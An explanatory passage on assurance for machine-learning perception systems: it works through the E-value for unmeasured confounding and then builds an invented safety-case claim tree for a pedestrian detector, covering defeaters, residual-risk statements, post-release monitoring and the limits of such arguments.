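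In 2017, Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed the E-value, a measure of how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain a result. It is calculated from a risk ratio (RR), the risk in one group divided by the risk in another.

Suppose a detector misses pedestrians three times as often with camera B as with camera A. The camera might be responsible, or the cars with camera B might drive more often on dark streets, which nobody recorded. Let a be the number of times as common darkness is with camera B, and b the factor by which darkness raises the miss rate. The largest risk ratio that darkness alone can produce is:

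ab / (a + b − 1)

Setting a and b to the same value E, and the whole expression to RR, gives E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0. The solution is the E-value:

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 3, this is 3 + √6, or about 5.4. In the extreme case, all encounters with camera B and 18.4% of those with camera A happen in the dark. If the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in the light and 5.45% in the dark, its miss rates are 5.45% with camera B and 1.82% with camera A. The risk ratio is 3 even though the camera has no effect. If one of the two links is weaker, the other must be stronger. With a = 4, for example, b would have to be 9.

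The same reasoning applies to comparisons between recorded groups, such as two cameras or two hospitals. With a small change, it also works for a claim of no difference. Suppose two cameras have equal miss rates, but the developer worries that camera B doubles the risk of a miss and that easier routes hide this. For that to be true, both links would have to be at least 2 + √2, or about 3.4. An engineer who knows the routes can judge whether that is plausible.

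Applying the E-value to a whole image model is much more doubtful. An epidemiologist may find an E-value of 5.4 reassuring because few unmeasured factors are that strongly linked to both the treatment and the disease. Links in image collections can be far stronger. Pneumonia was 28 times as common in Mount Sinai's X-rays as in the NIH's, and in the first COVID-19 dataset, an image's source perfectly predicted its label.

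The formula also compares two groups on one named factor, while a network can combine thousands of faint cues. It covers common causes, but not cues that result from the disease or from the selection of images. It shows what could explain an existing difference, but doesn't predict what will happen when a correlation disappears. G-AUDIT's worst-case calibration comes closer to predicting that, though it needs a recorded attribute.

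### A claim tree for a pedestrian detector

Safety engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with a main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the ends. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard notation for these trees, which also shows each claim's assumptions and context. The argument holds only while that context applies. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it.

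In this invented example, a camera system warns a city driver about pedestrians. The main claim is that, in the stated conditions, it misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians in plain view, including any misses caused by cues that nobody recorded. Four claims support it:

1. The detector doesn't need help from the surroundings. In 1,200 coin-flip scenes, it missed none of the 600 pedestrians. A network that saw only the photographs taken before the flip had an AUC of 0.51, with a 95% range of 0.48 to 0.54.
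2. The detector also works on real streets. An outside company recorded 1,500 encounters in three cities, and the detector missed six people, or 0.4%. The upper 95% limit is 0.8%.
3. The streets in the test represent those where customers will drive. The company chose its routes at random from a map of the intended area.
4. The developer will notice if performance gets worse, and will act on it.

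The developer then asks people outside the project to look for defeaters:

| Claim | Defeater | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cone marked the actor's position | The cone was also there in the empty scenes | Answered |
| 1 | All the actors wore reflective vests | No misses in 100 extra scenes with ordinary clothes, so the upper limit is 3% | Partly answered |
| 2 | Misses may be concentrated in one group | The detector missed 3 of 200 people away from crossings, so the upper limit is 3.9% | Claim fails |
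| 3 | The company recorded only in dry weather | The developer limits the system to dry weather | Answered by a narrower claim |
| 4 | The camera and the radar may miss the same people | Staff also check a random sample of video | Partly answered |

The third defeater is the most serious. The evidence doesn't support the claim for people who cross between junctions, even though the overall limit of 0.8% looks acceptable. Narrowing the claim would not help, because the developer can switch the system off in the rain but can't prevent pedestrians from crossing between junctions. The detector has to improve whatever the cause, but to choose the right repair, the team needs to know whether the detector relied on the crossing or found these people harder to see.

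Suppose the developer retrains the detector and repeats all the tests, because a repair can create new weaknesses. It now misses 1 of 600 people away from crossings and 3 of 1,300 near them. The upper limits are 0.8% and 0.6%. A residual-risk statement, which describes the risk that remains after all this work, could then read as follows:

"In dry weather, on the types of street tested, the detector misses at most 0.8% of pedestrians in plain view, with 95% confidence for each of the two groups. The tests provide little evidence about situations that make up fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. If the detector always failed in one such situation, we would expect only about two misses in our 1,900 test encounters, too few to reveal a pattern."

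### Monitoring after release

Road use provides far more encounters than any test. In a million encounters, a situation that arises once in 1,000 would occur about 1,000 times. If the detector always failed in that situation, there would be enough misses for slice discovery to group, provided somebody knew about them.

A detector doesn't record the people it misses, so the developer needs another source of evidence. The system can save the video when the radar tracks an object that the camera misses, or when the driver brakes hard without a warning. These triggers are easy to run, but they find only misses that another sensor or a person has detected. Staff should therefore also label a random sample of ordinary video. Even a small sample can reveal misses that none of the triggers catch, though finding rare ones will take longer.

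The safety case should specify in advance what the developer will do if the results are bad. For example, the developer could promise to disable the function if the lower 95% limit of the measured miss rate exceeds 1%, or if five similar misses occur in a month. Without such a rule, people under commercial pressure would have to decide afterwards how much evidence is enough.

Monitoring can't replace the earlier tests, because each miss on the road puts a person at risk. It also has to continue after the first good results, because a new clothing fashion, a camera update or a move to another city can break a correlation that had held until then.

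### Bounded confidence or a list of known worries

A sceptic can object that a claim tree contains only the defeaters somebody thought of. Nobody listed the inverted colours of the emergency department's X-rays at Mount Sinai before researchers looked at the images. A longer list would not solve this, since its length doesn't show how much is missing. A neat diagram may make a certifier more confident than is justified by the evidence. Paterson and colleagues themselves warn that reusing a standard argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. Borg and colleagues cite earlier researchers who consider it an open question when a safety case has covered a concern well enough.

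SMIRK supports this objection. Its safety case followed the full method and passed an internal inspection, but the team didn't mention the road worker in its analysis by group. However, an outsider can find the problem with simple arithmetic because the team published detailed results instead of just stating that the system had passed.

Audits, checklists and edited images can address only the features people have chosen to examine, so they are the most open to the objection that an unrecorded confounder remains. The objection is weaker against random assignment and random sampling, which also cover causes nobody has imagined. A certifier can use a random sample to quantify the remaining risk, as long as future encounters resemble the sampled ones.

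The condition that the streets, hospitals or patients will stay similar is itself a claim about unrecorded variables, and no test before release can fully establish it. Confidence in the number therefore can't exceed confidence in that condition. This evidence may be enough to justify a limited release of a driver-warning system with a narrow purpose and a working monitor. It justifies much less for a system that acts alone, where one systematic failure could kill many people before anyone notices a pattern.
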